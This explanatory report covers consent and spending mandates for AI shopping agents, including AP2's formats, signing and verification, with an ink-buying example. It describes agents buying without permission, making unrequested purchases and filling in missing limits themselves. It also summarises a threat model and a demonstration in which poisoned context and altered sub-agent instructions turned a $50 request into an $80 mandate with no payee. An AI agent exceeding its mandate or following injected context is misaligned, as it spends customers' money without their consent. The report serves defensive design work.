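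### Why the limit needs care

Even complete terms don't settle which purchases the customer wants the agent to make alone. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked fifteen people to play shoppers with given histories and choose "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically" in 270 fashion and hotel cases. When the item suited the shopper, the information was complete, the price was normal and returns were possible, 37 of 63 judgments were still "don't buy" or "confirm first". The participants also disagreed a great deal, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

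Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control* reports similar reluctance in a survey of 26,000 people across 16 countries. While 74% were open to an agent completing specific shopping tasks at their request, only 9% were open to one buying independently within limits they had set.

The sixteen language models that Shimizu and colleagues tested were much less reluctant. Under neutral or permissive instructions, they went ahead in 91% to 99% of otherwise favourable cases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the shopper's stated limit. When the price was 20% above the limit, they went ahead only 0.4% of the time. So the models kept to the stated limit but barely distinguished between prices below it. If a customer names $60 as the most they could tolerate, the agent may be as likely to pay $54 as $31. A customer who also wants cheap ink needs a mandate that includes that preference separately.

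Giving the models a person's written rules made them less likely to buy without permission. The researchers turned each judge's choices into a short card, with entries such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the model's instructions. Without the card, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where the judge had not allowed an automatic purchase. With it, the rate fell for every model, by 35 percentage points on average, to between 11% and 48%. But the models also missed 36% of the purchases the judge would have allowed, up from 15%. These figures probably overstate the cards' benefit, because the researchers derived the cards from the same cases they used for testing. Two of the fifteen judges also co-wrote the paper.

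### Forms, conversation, templates and suggested limits

Every customer who fills in a form gets the same questions, so the request for a card is never left out. A number typed into a box marked "maximum, including delivery" needs no interpretation. But a form has no field for a wish its designer didn't foresee, such as "not from the shop that lost my last parcel".

Customers can express any wish in free conversation, but a model then has to translate it into rules that software can enforce. The closest evidence comes from access control, where researchers translate sentences about who may use which files or systems into such rules. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) found that several models were nearly perfect on simple requests that needed no context, but accuracy fell as the wording became more abstract. "No more than $60" is a simple request in this sense, while "shops I've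 bought from before" needs context. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) translated 372 access statements into Rego, a language for writing such rules. Its results suggest that interpreting and validating the sentences is harder than writing the code.

Turning the finished rule back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original can catch mistranslations. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) combines this comparison with simpler rule checks. In one test, the researchers inserted 650 errors, such as a wrong actor or a permission turned into a prohibition. The better of two language models found 94.6% of them, while wrongly flagging 4.5% of 691 correct rules. It did less well on the 31 errors that had arisen naturally in 714 sentences. Together with the rule checks, the same model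 found 26 of these by sending 75 sentences to human review.

The five missed errors come to about seven per thousand sentences. If shopping requests were equally hard to translate, which nobody has shown, roughly one three-sentence mandate in fifty would still contain an error after review. That rate may be tolerable for buying ink but is high for managing an investment account. The comparison also can't detect what the customer left out. For example, "Keep the printer in ink" passes the round-trip comparison even though it doesn't specify which printer.

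Templates fall in between. A provider could offer a ready-made mandate for household supplies that lists the details customers often leave out and fills in cautious defaults. This would save the customer several questions, but whoever writes the template decides what most people will approve. A provider that earns commission has a reason to make the template permissive.

Suggested limits raise the same worry more sharply. If past cartridges cost $49 to $54, the agent can reasonably suggest a limit of $60 to a customer who doesn't know what ink costs. But models are about as willing to buy near a limit as far below it, so suggesting $90 could lead the agent to spend close to that much. The agent should base its suggestion on prices the customer has paid, not on how often they pressed "approve". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals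 may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference. If the customer has already given a number, the agent should leave it unchanged.

The methods work best together. Conversation is good for finding out the customer's terms, a template can remind the agent what to ask, and form fields should record the amounts, dates, shops and card. The agent can use past purchases to suggest a limit when the customer has none in mind.

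### Why "ask me first" protects less than it seems to

Customers who can't decide on a term could be allowed to choose "ask me". In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass.

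One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 54% in the group with the AI reviewer and 60% in the group that decided everything. Only the difference between the rule-writers and the group that decided everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually said yes. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. They approved the lounge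 pass 19 times out of 31, compared with 11 out of 34 in the group that decided everything.

Fatigue doesn't explain this result, because the rule-writers saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18. Writing rules may have made them more trusting, but Yan's experiment can't show that. The experiment also had no real money at stake, and some participants joined late and went straight into the rule-writing group, although the result was similar without them. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, which should worry designers.

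Fatigue could make things worse over months of use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests per session, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. Incident reports leave out the times when approval worked, so these numbers don't measure how often it fails, but it could fail in the same two ways with an ink agent.

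This is a reason to make the ink mandate's $60 and $200 limits hard and to keep "ask" for a few cases, such as when every listed shop has run out. Yan suggests showing customers, before they choose "ask", which future actions the agent would refer to them. After several similar decisions, the agent could also propose a narrower rule for the customer to confirm. In a related approach, ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only for the same tool and within set bounds on what the tool may do. A customer's approval of a $40 order from a new shop would not cover a later $58 one.

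A request for step-up approval should state the financial effect of approving. A customer can judge "Pay $54 for a black cartridge, leaving $38 until December" but learns almost nothing from "Approve checkout?" The running total matters most when each payment looks harmless on its own, such as a fourth order that brings total spending to $215. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen for these cases that links the requested action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect.

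### What can go wrong before the signature

Someone may also tamper with the material from which the agent drafts the mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses AP2 version 0.2, the April 2026 release that added purchases made while the customer is away. The paper assumes that the cryptography works and nobody can forge a signature, then looks for what could still go wrong.

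The answer depends on which of five architectures a company uses to deploy the protocol. In the first and simplest, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent. In the second, each agent has its own tool server, a program that supplies services such as price quotes. In the third, either side may divide its work among several sub-agents, one of which might check consent. In the fourth, a marketplace, the shopping agent deals with a single company that passes orders to sellers. In the fifth, both sides use the same tool server, so one compromised server can mislead both.

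Across these architectures, they catalogued 48 threats in five families and rated eight as high risk.

| What the threat corrupts | Threats | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| The material from which an agent drafts or carries out a mandate | 10 | Poisoned context before signing; manipulated tool inputs |
| The link between an action and the party responsible | 9 | Confusion over which party is calling a shared service |
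| The software and services that the parties trust | 13 | Changed instructions in a sub-agent; silent fallback to an older AP2 version; tool requests that reach the wrong server |
| The link between what the customer approved and what happens | 9 | Unsigned risk data |
| The record of who did what | 7 | One merchant's data leaking to another on a shared platform |

Each rating is the average of two scores out of ten, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks exist only as demonstrations. One score covers conventional software severity and the other covers features of agents such as autonomy and memory. A rating of 7.0 or more counts as high. Poisoned context, for example, scores 8.3 and 6.5, which gives a rating of 7.2.

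One person assigned the original severity ratings. To check them, eight experts from universities and industry each scored 15 of 25 selected threats, and their scores fell in the original severity band in 111 of 120 comparisons. This is good evidence that other people can apply the scoring method consistently, but it doesn't measure how likely the attacks are. The method also gives extra weight to agent-specific features. One threat rated below the high band is an agent that fills in missing limits itself instead of asking the customer. This needs no attacker, so it could easily be more common than the eight threats rated above it.

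Aviv and colleagues also checked the catalogue against an automated threat-modelling tool. The tool's 124 scenarios covered 32 of the 48 threats, fully or partly, and added no new ones. After settling one disagreement, two outside annotators agreed that the other 16 threats were valid and distinct.

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the researchers built a test bed spanning all five architectures. Five demonstrations on it covered the eight high-risk threats and showed that the failures are possible under the stated conditions. Other companies' systems may differ, and the tests didn't include card networks or issuing banks.

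The team also wrote a scanner that looks for these threats in a company's implementation. It inspects code and settings, uses a language model to compare how the parties interpret the same transaction, and runs trial attacks on a temporary copy. Using all three methods together, it found 14 of the 18 threats in the test bed. It caught all six where both sides shared a tool server, four of five with separate tool servers, three of five with sub-agents and one of two in the marketplace. One of the threats it missed was poisoned context in the sub-agent architecture, which matters for the case below. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the agent's draft matches the request.

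### How a $50 request became an $80 mandate

In one demonstration, a customer asks for one camera at no more than $50 but ends up approving a mandate that allows $80 and names no payee. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. All the signatures are valid, and the payment is within the signed terms.

The first check to fail compared the draft with the request. A sub-agent, itself a language model, was supposed to raise an alarm if the draft exceeded the customer's limit or dropped a restriction. A software update had changed its instructions so that it accepted deviations when the context seemed to justify them. Aviv and colleagues would move the alarm rule from the model into deterministic software, and record every change to a sub-agent's instructions as carefully as a change to code.

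The deployment also let the merchant's claims affect the customer's limits. The merchant's terms suggested that a $50 purchase might need authorisation for up to $80, and the agent copied the $80 figure into the draft. The fix is to record the source of each piece of information. A merchant may report a price or a fee, but nothing it supplies may raise a limit or remove a restriction.

The missing payee was a less obvious failure. The merchant's quote named no payee, so the agent's software wrote no payee restriction, and the mandate allowed payment to anyone. Software that converts quotes into terms should treat a missing field as an error, not as permission to pay any shop.

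The trusted surface was the last safeguard. It showed the customer both the $80 ceiling and the lack of a payee restriction, but presented them as headroom for the checkout, next to an expected price of $50. It gave no warning, and the customer took that as reassurance.

### What the trusted surface must show and refuse

AP2 requires the trusted surface to obtain informed consent and forbids it from delegating any processing to a language model. The camera case shows that this isn't enough, because the surface can accurately display a bad draft mandate. Aviv and colleagues want the surface to show the exact maximum instead of a general price range, and to indicate when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. It should reject a mandate with a maximum above the customer's limit. It should also reject one without a payee restriction unless the customer has explicitly agreed to that, and it should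 sign exactly what it displayed.

The refusals probably protect customers more than the display does. The camera customer could see the $80, and Yan's participants approved most of the unrequested actions that came back to them. But the surface can refuse an excessive maximum only if it has the customer's real limit, and under AP2 the agent supplies the draft. If the agent also reports what the customer asked for, a misled agent can give $80 in both the draft and the report, and the comparison will pass.

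The surface therefore needs to get the important limits directly from the customer. The simplest solution is for the customer to type $60 and $200 into the trusted surface and to select the shops and card there. The agent can still explain the choices and draft the rest. This adds perhaps half a minute to a mandate that lasts six months. For the ink request, the final screen might look like this:

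> You asked: "Keep the printer in ink. Spend no more than $60 at a time or $200 over the next six months. Use shops I've bought from before."
>
> The agent may buy ink for the printer you selected without asking you again.
>
> - Most it can pay at once: $60, including tax and delivery
> - Most it can pay in total: $200, and refunds do not raise this limit
> - Shops: only the four you selected
> - Card: only the one you selected
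> - Subscriptions: none
>
> The agent suggested the terms on delivery, refunds and subscriptions. You can change them.

The screen should also show the names of the shops, the last four digits of the card and the exact end date. If the customer wants no restriction on shops, it should display "any shop, including ones you have never used", since people easily overlook an empty field. It should leave out the merchant's reasons for wanting a higher limit, because those reasons only helped to mislead the camera customer.

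Approval counts only if the customer gives it on this screen. Aviv and colleagues' catalogue includes tool prompts that look like a request for consent but leave no record on the trusted surface, and a hijacked screen that shows the customer a decoy while they authorise something else. A "yes" typed to the agent can help it improve the draft, but no verifier should accept it as approval of the mandate.

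## Writing the mandate so that software can check it

The customer approved the ink mandate as a list of ordinary sentences. The agent provider must now turn "at most $60, including tax and delivery" into a number, a currency and a rule for comparing that number with the amount charged. Under Yossif's test, every verifier should reach the same verdict on the same payment, but current formats can fail this test even on the dollar amounts.

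### The parts of a mandate

A mandate has to record who grants the authority, who receives it, what the agent may do, for how long, whether it may pass the authority on, and who signed. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, writes this as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

> M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ)

| Part | Meaning | In the ink mandate |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | A reference the customer can use to withdraw it |
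| P | The principal, who grants the authority | The customer |
| A | The agent, identified by its key, deployment and model version | The customer's shopping agent |
| Σ | The scope, a set of grants that each cover one tool | Placing orders for ink |
| Γ | Conditions on the circumstances, such as the time of day | None |
| V | The validity period | June 1 to November 30 |
| D | The rule on passing authority to other agents | Not allowed |
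| σ | The principal's signature over everything above | The customer's signed approval |

Racioppi based the design on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law so that both lawyers and engineers could read it. He concedes that treating a signed file as a legal act of delegation is not settled doctrine.

Because the model version is part of the agent's identity, a provider that replaced the model in September would presumably need the customer to approve a new mandate. Under the delegation rule, an agent can only narrow the authority it passes on. If the customer had allowed delegation, the ink agent could give a second agent a limit of $40 but not $80, and it couldn't let that agent skip confirmation for a purchase that needs it.

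Each grant has four parts, g = (τ, Π, κ, q). The first, τ, names a tool, such as "place order", and Π is the set of constraints on what the agent may ask that tool to do. The third, κ, determines whether the agent may act alone, and q is an optional quota, such as a budget or a maximum number of orders.

The constraints in Π use a closed language, meaning a short, fixed list of tests. A test can check whether a value equals another value, belongs to a list, falls within a numerical range or begins with certain characters, or whether a field is present or absent. A constraint can therefore require that "the amount is between 0 and 6000 cents", but not that "the shop has good reviews", and it can't include even a small program that looks up the reviews. Racioppi accepts these limits so that every check finishes quickly and anyone can explain a verdict in one line per constraint.

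### Execute, ask or forbid

The value of κ is *auto*, *confirm* or *forbid*. If the grant covering an action is marked *auto*, the action goes ahead. If it is marked *confirm*, the action waits for a person's decision. If it is marked *forbid*, the system refuses the action but keeps the attempt visible in the log. The system also refuses any action that no grant covers, and no language model takes part in the decision.

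This suits a customer who wants the agent to ask about a new shop when the familiar ones are out of stock. An automatic grant could cover the chosen cartridges at the chosen shops for up to $60, and a *confirm* grant could cover the same cartridges anywhere else. But Racioppi attaches each quota to a single grant, so the $200 budget on the automatic grant wouldn't count purchases made under the *confirm* grant. The software would need a running total shared by both grants.

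*Forbid* also works differently from what most people would expect, because it doesn't override an automatic grant. Under Racioppi's decision rule, the system permits an action if any automatic grant covers it. Suppose a mandate has one grant that automatically allows any shop and another that forbids a particular shop. An order from that shop matches both grants, so the system permits it. The provider can't fix this by adding "except this shop" to the automatic grant, because the constraint language has no test for "not equal". Instead, the provider has to list the acceptable shops. That is probably safer anyway, but a customer who sees "forbid" on a screen will assume that it blocks the shop.

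Racioppi reports no results because the system is still being built, but he commits to a set of measurements. For automatic decisions, the delay added to 95% of calls should be at most 5% of a tool's median running time, and the log should contain every call even when parts of the system crash. He also plans to measure the share of real authorisation needs that the closed language can express, but sets no target. This share matters most for writing mandates, because if the language can't express many needs, people will leave terms out or put them in free text that nothing enforces.

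### From AP2's first version to its second

Mandato can govern any tool an agent uses, while AP2 has predefined terms for purchases. Google announced AP2 on September 16, 2025. Version 0.1 had an Intent Mandate for the customer's instructions, a Cart Mandate for a particular basket and a Payment Mandate for the payment. In the concert-ticket example from PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, the customer sets detailed rules in an Intent Mandate, and the agent generates the Cart Mandate when the tickets go on sale.

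Version 0.2 also covers purchases made in the customer's absence, but splits the terms between a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, each of which can be open or closed. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys. The credential provider and any card network involved check the Payment Mandate, which covers how the agent pays. The shop therefore doesn't have to learn the customer's total budget, and the bank doesn't have to learn what is in the basket.

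In the ink example, the customer approves open versions of both mandates in June. When the cartridge runs low in July, the agent adds closed versions with the exact basket and price and signs them with its agent key. AP2's documentation still described version 0.2 on August 25, 2026.

Version 0.2 defines two constraints for open Checkout Mandates and eight for open Payment Mandates.

| Constraint | A purchase passes if |
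|---|---|
| *Checkout:* allowed merchants | The shop is on the list |
| *Checkout:* line items | The basket holds exactly the required quantities of listed products and nothing else |
| *Payment:* amount range | The amount is between the minimum and maximum, in the same currency |
| *Payment:* budget | This amount plus all earlier approved amounts does not exceed the maximum |
| *Payment:* agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within any maximum |
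| *Payment:* allowed payees | The payee is on the list |
| *Payment:* allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list |
| *Payment:* allowed initiation providers | The company that starts the bank transfer for the customer is on the list |
| *Payment:* execution date | The payment date falls within the permitted window |
| *Payment:* reference | The order comes under the particular Checkout Mandate tied to this Payment Mandate |

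Most of these rules are clear enough that two programmers would write the same check, but the recurrence rule is ambiguous. A purchase passes if the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences", and it is unclear whether these include the purchase under review. If the maximum is five and a verifier counts only earlier purchases, a sixth purchase passes because the count is still five.

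### Why an unknown constraint must fail

AP2 lets anyone define more constraints. Each new one needs a unique name, a description of its fields and an exact rule for evaluating it. For example, an agent provider might define a "returnable" constraint that passes only if the customer can send the product back within 30 days.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires verifiers to treat any unknown constraint as failed. Otherwise, a shop whose software predates the term "returnable" could skip it, check the rest, and sell the customer a cartridge they can't return, even though the mandate ruled that out. Under the rule, the shop returns an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the customer may then be able to approve the exact purchase in person.

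The drawback is that every unusual term reduces the number of shops where the mandate works, so a provider has a commercial reason to leave "returnable" out. A verifier blocks a purchase if it doesn't recognise a constraint, but it can't detect that one is missing, so it lets the purchase through, as happened with the missing payee restriction in the camera case. Mandato refuses everything that no grant covers, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a grant that covers "place order" and has no constraint on the shop covers every shop.

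### The ink mandate as data

Here is the ink mandate in AP2's format, with an added limit of five purchases. It names only two of the customer's four shops to keep the example short. The real file would leave out the explanatory notes after the double slashes.

```json
[
  {
    "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",      // what to buy
    "constraints": [
      { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
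        "allowed": [
          { "id": "shop_a", "name": "Shop A" },
          { "id": "shop_b", "name": "Shop B" }
        ] },
      { "type": "checkout.line_items",
        "items": [
          { "id": "black_ink",
            "acceptable_items": [
              { "id": "BK-410", "title": "Black, manufacturer's own" },
              { "id": "BK-410-C", "title": "Black, compatible" }
            ],
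            "quantity": 1 }                // exactly one per order
        ] }
    ],
    "cnf": { "jwk": "AGENT KEY" },         // only this agent may use it
    "exp": 1796083200                      // ends as December 1 begins
  },
  {
    "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",       // how to pay
    "constraints": [
      { "type": "payment.amount_range",
        "currency": "USD", "max": 6000 },  // $60 a purchase, in cents
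      { "type": "payment.budget",
        "currency": "USD", "max": 20000 }, // $200 in total, in cents
      { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
        "frequency": "ON_DEMAND",
        "max_occurrences": 5 },            // five purchases at most
      { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
        "allowed": [
          { "id": "shop_a", "name": "Shop A" },
          { "id": "shop_b", "name": "Shop B" }
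        ] },
      { "type": "payment.allowed_payment_instruments",
        "allowed": [ { "id": "card_1", "type": "card" } ] },
      { "type": "payment.reference",       // ties it to the mandate above
        "conditional_transaction_id": "HASH OF CHECKOUT MANDATE" }
    ],
    "cnf": { "jwk": "AGENT KEY" },
    "exp": 1796083200
  }
]
```

The shops appear twice because different verifiers read the two mandates. Some of the customer's other terms need no separate field. The amount range applies to the whole transaction, so tax and delivery count towards the $60. The budget rule adds up approved amounts and never subtracts refunds, which is the default the customer accepted.

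The expiry date needs more thought. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. The ink mandate has to last six months, so an error in it could do damage for much longer.

The product list can also match the wrong product, because a verifier compares only the `id`, which is often the shop's own stock number. The `title` helps the customer read the mandate but doesn't affect the verdict. If Shop B uses BK-410 for a colour cartridge, the mandate allows the agent to buy it there, because AP2 checks shops and products separately and can't tie a product to one shop.

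### What the format cannot express

The hardest requirement to express in the ink mandate is that the agent should buy one cartridge at a time, several times over. AP2's line-item rule doesn't support splitting an open Checkout Mandate across several checkouts. If the quantity were five, the agent would have to put five cartridges in a single basket, and even five compatible ones would cost $155. With a quantity of one, each order passes separately, but nothing in the Checkout Mandate counts the orders.

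The Payment Mandate does count them, using the recurrence and budget constraints. However, AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless a verifier rejected the previous attempt. Taken literally, this rule ends the ink mandate after one cartridge, so the recurrence constraint has no effect. Recurring purchases are presumably meant to be an exception, but the specification doesn't include one, so one agent provider might place the second order while another refuses.

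The customer could avoid the question by signing a separate pair of mandates for each of the five purchases. But then no single budget would apply to all five, and at $60 each they could cost $300. Keeping the total to $200 would require a limit of $40 per purchase, which would rule out the manufacturer's $54 cartridge.

The format cannot express other parts of the request. "Keep the printer in ink" means buying when the ink is low, but no constraint refers to the printer. An agent that placed five orders for compatible cartridges on the first day would satisfy every constraint. Changing the frequency to monthly would prevent that but could leave the customer without ink for weeks after a busy month.

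The customer also can't state a preference for cheaper ink in the mandate, because each constraint only accepts or rejects a purchase and never compares acceptable ones. The customer can't mark the list of shops as something to ask about either. If a mandate doesn't approve the requested purchase, AP2 treats that as a final rejection, and it suggests going back to the customer mainly for constraints that a verifier can't evaluate. If both shops ran out of ink, the agent would have to notice and request a new mandate on the trusted surface.

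Customers may also lose a refund if their instructions are vague. American Express plans to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error if a registered agent sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the protection may not cover instructions that are subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice". A customer buying ink is therefore better off naming the specific cartridges than asking for good ones.

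### How $200 can become $20,000

The ink mandate gives $60 as 6000 because AP2 measures amounts in minor units, which are cents for US dollars. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in the amount range as an integer in these units. But in the May 2026 text, the example directly below the definition sets the maximum to 100.50, which isn't an integer and would be an implausible limit of $1.005. A longer example on the same page matches the definition, with a maximum of 20000 and a payment of 19900 for a $199 pair of shoes.

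The budget is more confusing, because AP2 doesn't specify a unit for it. The field accepts any number, and the example is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. A careful programmer could write 6000 for the $60 limit and 200.00 for the $200 budget in the same mandate. A verifier that works in cents would read the budget as $2 and refuse the first cartridge. The customer would lose no money, but the reverse mistake is more serious. If the mandate gives the budget as 20000 and the verifier reads it as dollars, the agent could spend up to $20,000 instead of $200.

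How much the agent could then spend depends on the other terms. If the verifier misreads only the budget, the $60 limit per purchase and the maximum of five purchases still cap spending at $300. If it reads both amounts as dollars, a single purchase can cost $6,000, and the agent can spend the full $20,000 in four purchases.

On August 25, 2026, AP2's documentation still contained the 100.50 example and gave no unit for the budget. The decimals may be left over from an earlier format. Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.0*, the documentation for an AP2 software library, includes an amount type that stores decimals and follows a web standard for payment requests.

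Dividing every amount by 100 would fix the error for some currencies but introduce it for others, such as the yen, which has no smaller unit in use. *Format the amount value*, by the payment company Checkout.com, gives the example of a request with the amount 100 that charges 100 yen.

Two tests would catch the mistake before a customer loses money. Given the ink mandate, a verifier should accept a payment of 6000 and reject one of 6001. After three payments of $60, it should refuse a fourth of $20.01. It should also reject any mandate whose amounts aren't whole numbers, since a decimal point is good evidence that someone wrote the amount in dollars.

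### Verifiable Intent and other formats

Mastercard and Google launched Verifiable Intent in March 2026. The framework links the customer's identity, their instructions and the agent's action in a single tamper-resistant record, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. Kaushik explains that AP2 defines how the parties create and share the customer's terms, while Verifiable Intent lets them prove what those terms were. But Verifiable Intent also has its own statements of constraints, scope and delegation, and it can work without AP2. The customer's $60 limit could therefore appear in two formats, and it needs to mean the same thing in both.

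In any of these formats, software can enforce some fields, while others are only descriptive. An amount, a merchant's identifier or an expiry date can determine whether a payment goes through. AP2's product titles and card descriptions can't, and neither can the purpose in a Mandato mandate, which the system copies into every log entry. Descriptive text can still help a person settle a dispute months later. When the customer is away, Verifiable Intent is meant to give the merchant enough information, including some that falls short of a strict rule, to judge whether to ask for another confirmation. Two merchants could reasonably judge differently, so a customer who wants a firm limit shouldn't rely on the merchant's judgment.

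In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop both. That group is the obvious place to specify a unit for the budget. Kaushik warns that without coordination, protocols will inevitably diverge in how they represent consent and constraints.

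Some divergence has already begun. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, has released its own draft framework for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let participants in a card payment see information about what the customer authorised. American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on October 13. It records constraints such as the merchant and maximum budget, has the customer approve them, and then issues a token that the agent exchanges for a payment credential. ABC Money reports that Intent Intelligence has no live integrations yet.

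Two more general formats could cover parts of a mandate. The first is Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. Racioppi cites it as a way to carry detailed, structured permissions. A bank could use it to let an agent make one $54 payment to one shop, but the parties would still have to agree on what the fields mean. The second is a Policy Card, a machine-readable list of what a deployed agent must and must not do. It suits rules that apply to all of a provider's customers, such as a ban on storing card numbers. The $60 limit belongs in the individual mandate.

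### Mandates for invoices and investments

An agent that pays invoices or invests needs different terms.

| Term | Buying ink | Paying invoices | Investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive money | Named shops | Named suppliers, at known bank accounts | Named brokers |
| What the money may buy | Named cartridges | Goods or services on an order, not already paid for | Permitted kinds of asset |
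| Limit on one action | $60 | A separate limit for each supplier | A maximum per trade |
| Overall limit | $200 spent | A monthly total | A maximum loss, and a maximum share in any one company |
| When to ask | The listed shops have run out | The invoice has a new bank account or doesn't match the order | The agent wants a new kind of asset |

Suppose an office lets an agent pay its cleaners up to $500 a month and its landlord up to $3,000. In AP2, an amount range applies to every payee in the mandate, so one mandate naming both with a $3,000 maximum would also let the cleaners collect $3,000. The office therefore needs a separate mandate for each payee. Mandato can hold both limits in a single mandate, with one grant for each payee. It can also treat larger bills differently, as offices already do, with an automatic grant for repairs up to $500 and a *confirm* grant for those between $500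 and $3,000.

AP2's execution-date constraint matters more here than for ink, since an office may want to approve an invoice today and pay it on the 30th. The line-item constraint matters less. The office needs to know that the invoice matches an order and that nobody has paid it already, and AP2 has no constraint for either. It also describes a payee by an identifier, a name and an optional website, with no field for a bank account. If a fraudster changed only the account number on a genuine invoice, the payee's details could therefore still look correct.

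Investing makes the budget hard to define. Suppose a customer gives an agent $1,000, and the agent buys a fund for $1,000, sells it at the same price and wants to buy another. AP2's budget rule counts the two purchases as $2,000 of spending and blocks the second, although the customer would never have more than $1,000 invested. A budget of $10,000 would allow the trades but would no longer describe the customer's risk. If the agent can borrow to invest, it could lose more than $1,000.

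Limits on the whole portfolio, such as no more than 10% of the customer's money in any one company, are even harder to express in these formats. Mandato's constraints test the details of the agent's order, and an order to buy $200 of shares doesn't contain the customer's other holdings. Somebody has to calculate the resulting percentage and supply it as a field, and it shouldn't be the agent. A holding can also rise above 10% without a trade, because the company's shares went up. The mandate has to specify whether the agent should then sell, ask the customer or stop buying. It also has to specify the source of the prices, or two verifiers could value the same holding at 9.9% and 10.1% and disagree about the next trade.

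## Signing, presenting and withdrawing the mandate

Well-written terms protect the customer only if a shop or credential provider can tell that the customer approved them and that nobody has altered them since. AP2 uses digital signatures for this. A signature needs a pair of keys, two long numbers that software generates together. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the signed text hasn't changed. The check doesn't show who used the private key, so a mandate's trustworthiness depends on how well the keys are guarded.

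### One cartridge, from approval to payment

On June 1, the agent's software generates the agent key and puts its public half into both open mandates. The customer approves the terms on the trusted surface, which signs the mandates with the customer's key. Someone who copies the signed files can't spend with them, because every purchase also needs a signature made with the private half of the agent key.

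On July 6, the black cartridge runs low and the agent chooses the manufacturer's own at Shop A for $54. The remaining steps take seconds:

1. Shop A sends the agent a signed checkout, which lists the cartridge and the full price. The agent can't alter the price without breaking the shop's signature.
2. The agent's software calculates a hash of the signed checkout. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different one.
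3. The agent fills in a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, puts the same hash in both, and signs them with the agent key. Each also contains a link to the open mandate that the customer approved.
4. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and releases a payment credential.
5. The agent sends the Checkout Mandates and the credential to Shop A, which checks the order and asks its payment processor to collect $54.
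6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The shared hash ties the payment to this order. If the agent tried to use the same Payment Mandate for a $54 gift card, the gift card's checkout would have a different hash and the check would fail.

The payment companies see the hash but not the basket. An outsider could still try to work out the contents by hashing likely baskets and looking for a match. AP2 therefore tells shops to sign with a method such as ECDSA, which adds a new random number each time, so that identical baskets produce different hashes. AP2's documentation is inconsistent on this point, according to *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for catalogues and checkouts. Another AP2 page requires only that the signed data be unpredictable. A verifier that follows the stricter page could therefore reject a checkout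 from a shop that follows the looser one.

AP2 also uses selective disclosure to limit what each party learns from the open mandates. Instead of an item, the signed file contains a hash of the item combined with some random text. The agent later reveals the item and the random text to a verifier, which recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the file. Shop A learns that the customer approved Shop A and cartridge BK-410, but sees only meaningless strings in place of Shop B and the compatible cartridge.

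In AP2's example, the agent can hide entries in a list of permitted shops, but not the constraints that contain them. Hiding an entry is safe because the worst result is a refusal, whereas a credential provider that never saw the $60 limit would approve a $75 payment. Anyone who defines a new constraint has to specify which fields the agent may hide, and should keep the constraint visible.

### What each verifier has to check

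| Verifier | What it receives | What it must confirm | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Open and closed Checkout Mandates | The signatures are valid, the hash matches the checkout it signed, and the order satisfies the constraints on shops and products | Checkout Receipt |
| Credential provider, and the card network where involved | Open and closed Payment Mandates | The signatures are valid and the payment satisfies the constraints on amount, budget, payee and card | Payment credential, or a receipt with an error |
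| Shop's payment processor | Payment credential | The credential is for this checkout | Payment Receipt |

Each verifier sees only its own part of the purchase, so if one skips its checks, the others usually can't make up for it. Aviv and colleagues therefore want every verifier to do its own checking rather than rely on another party's word. If the agent provider is also the credential provider, it checks its own agent's spending, and the customer loses an independent check.

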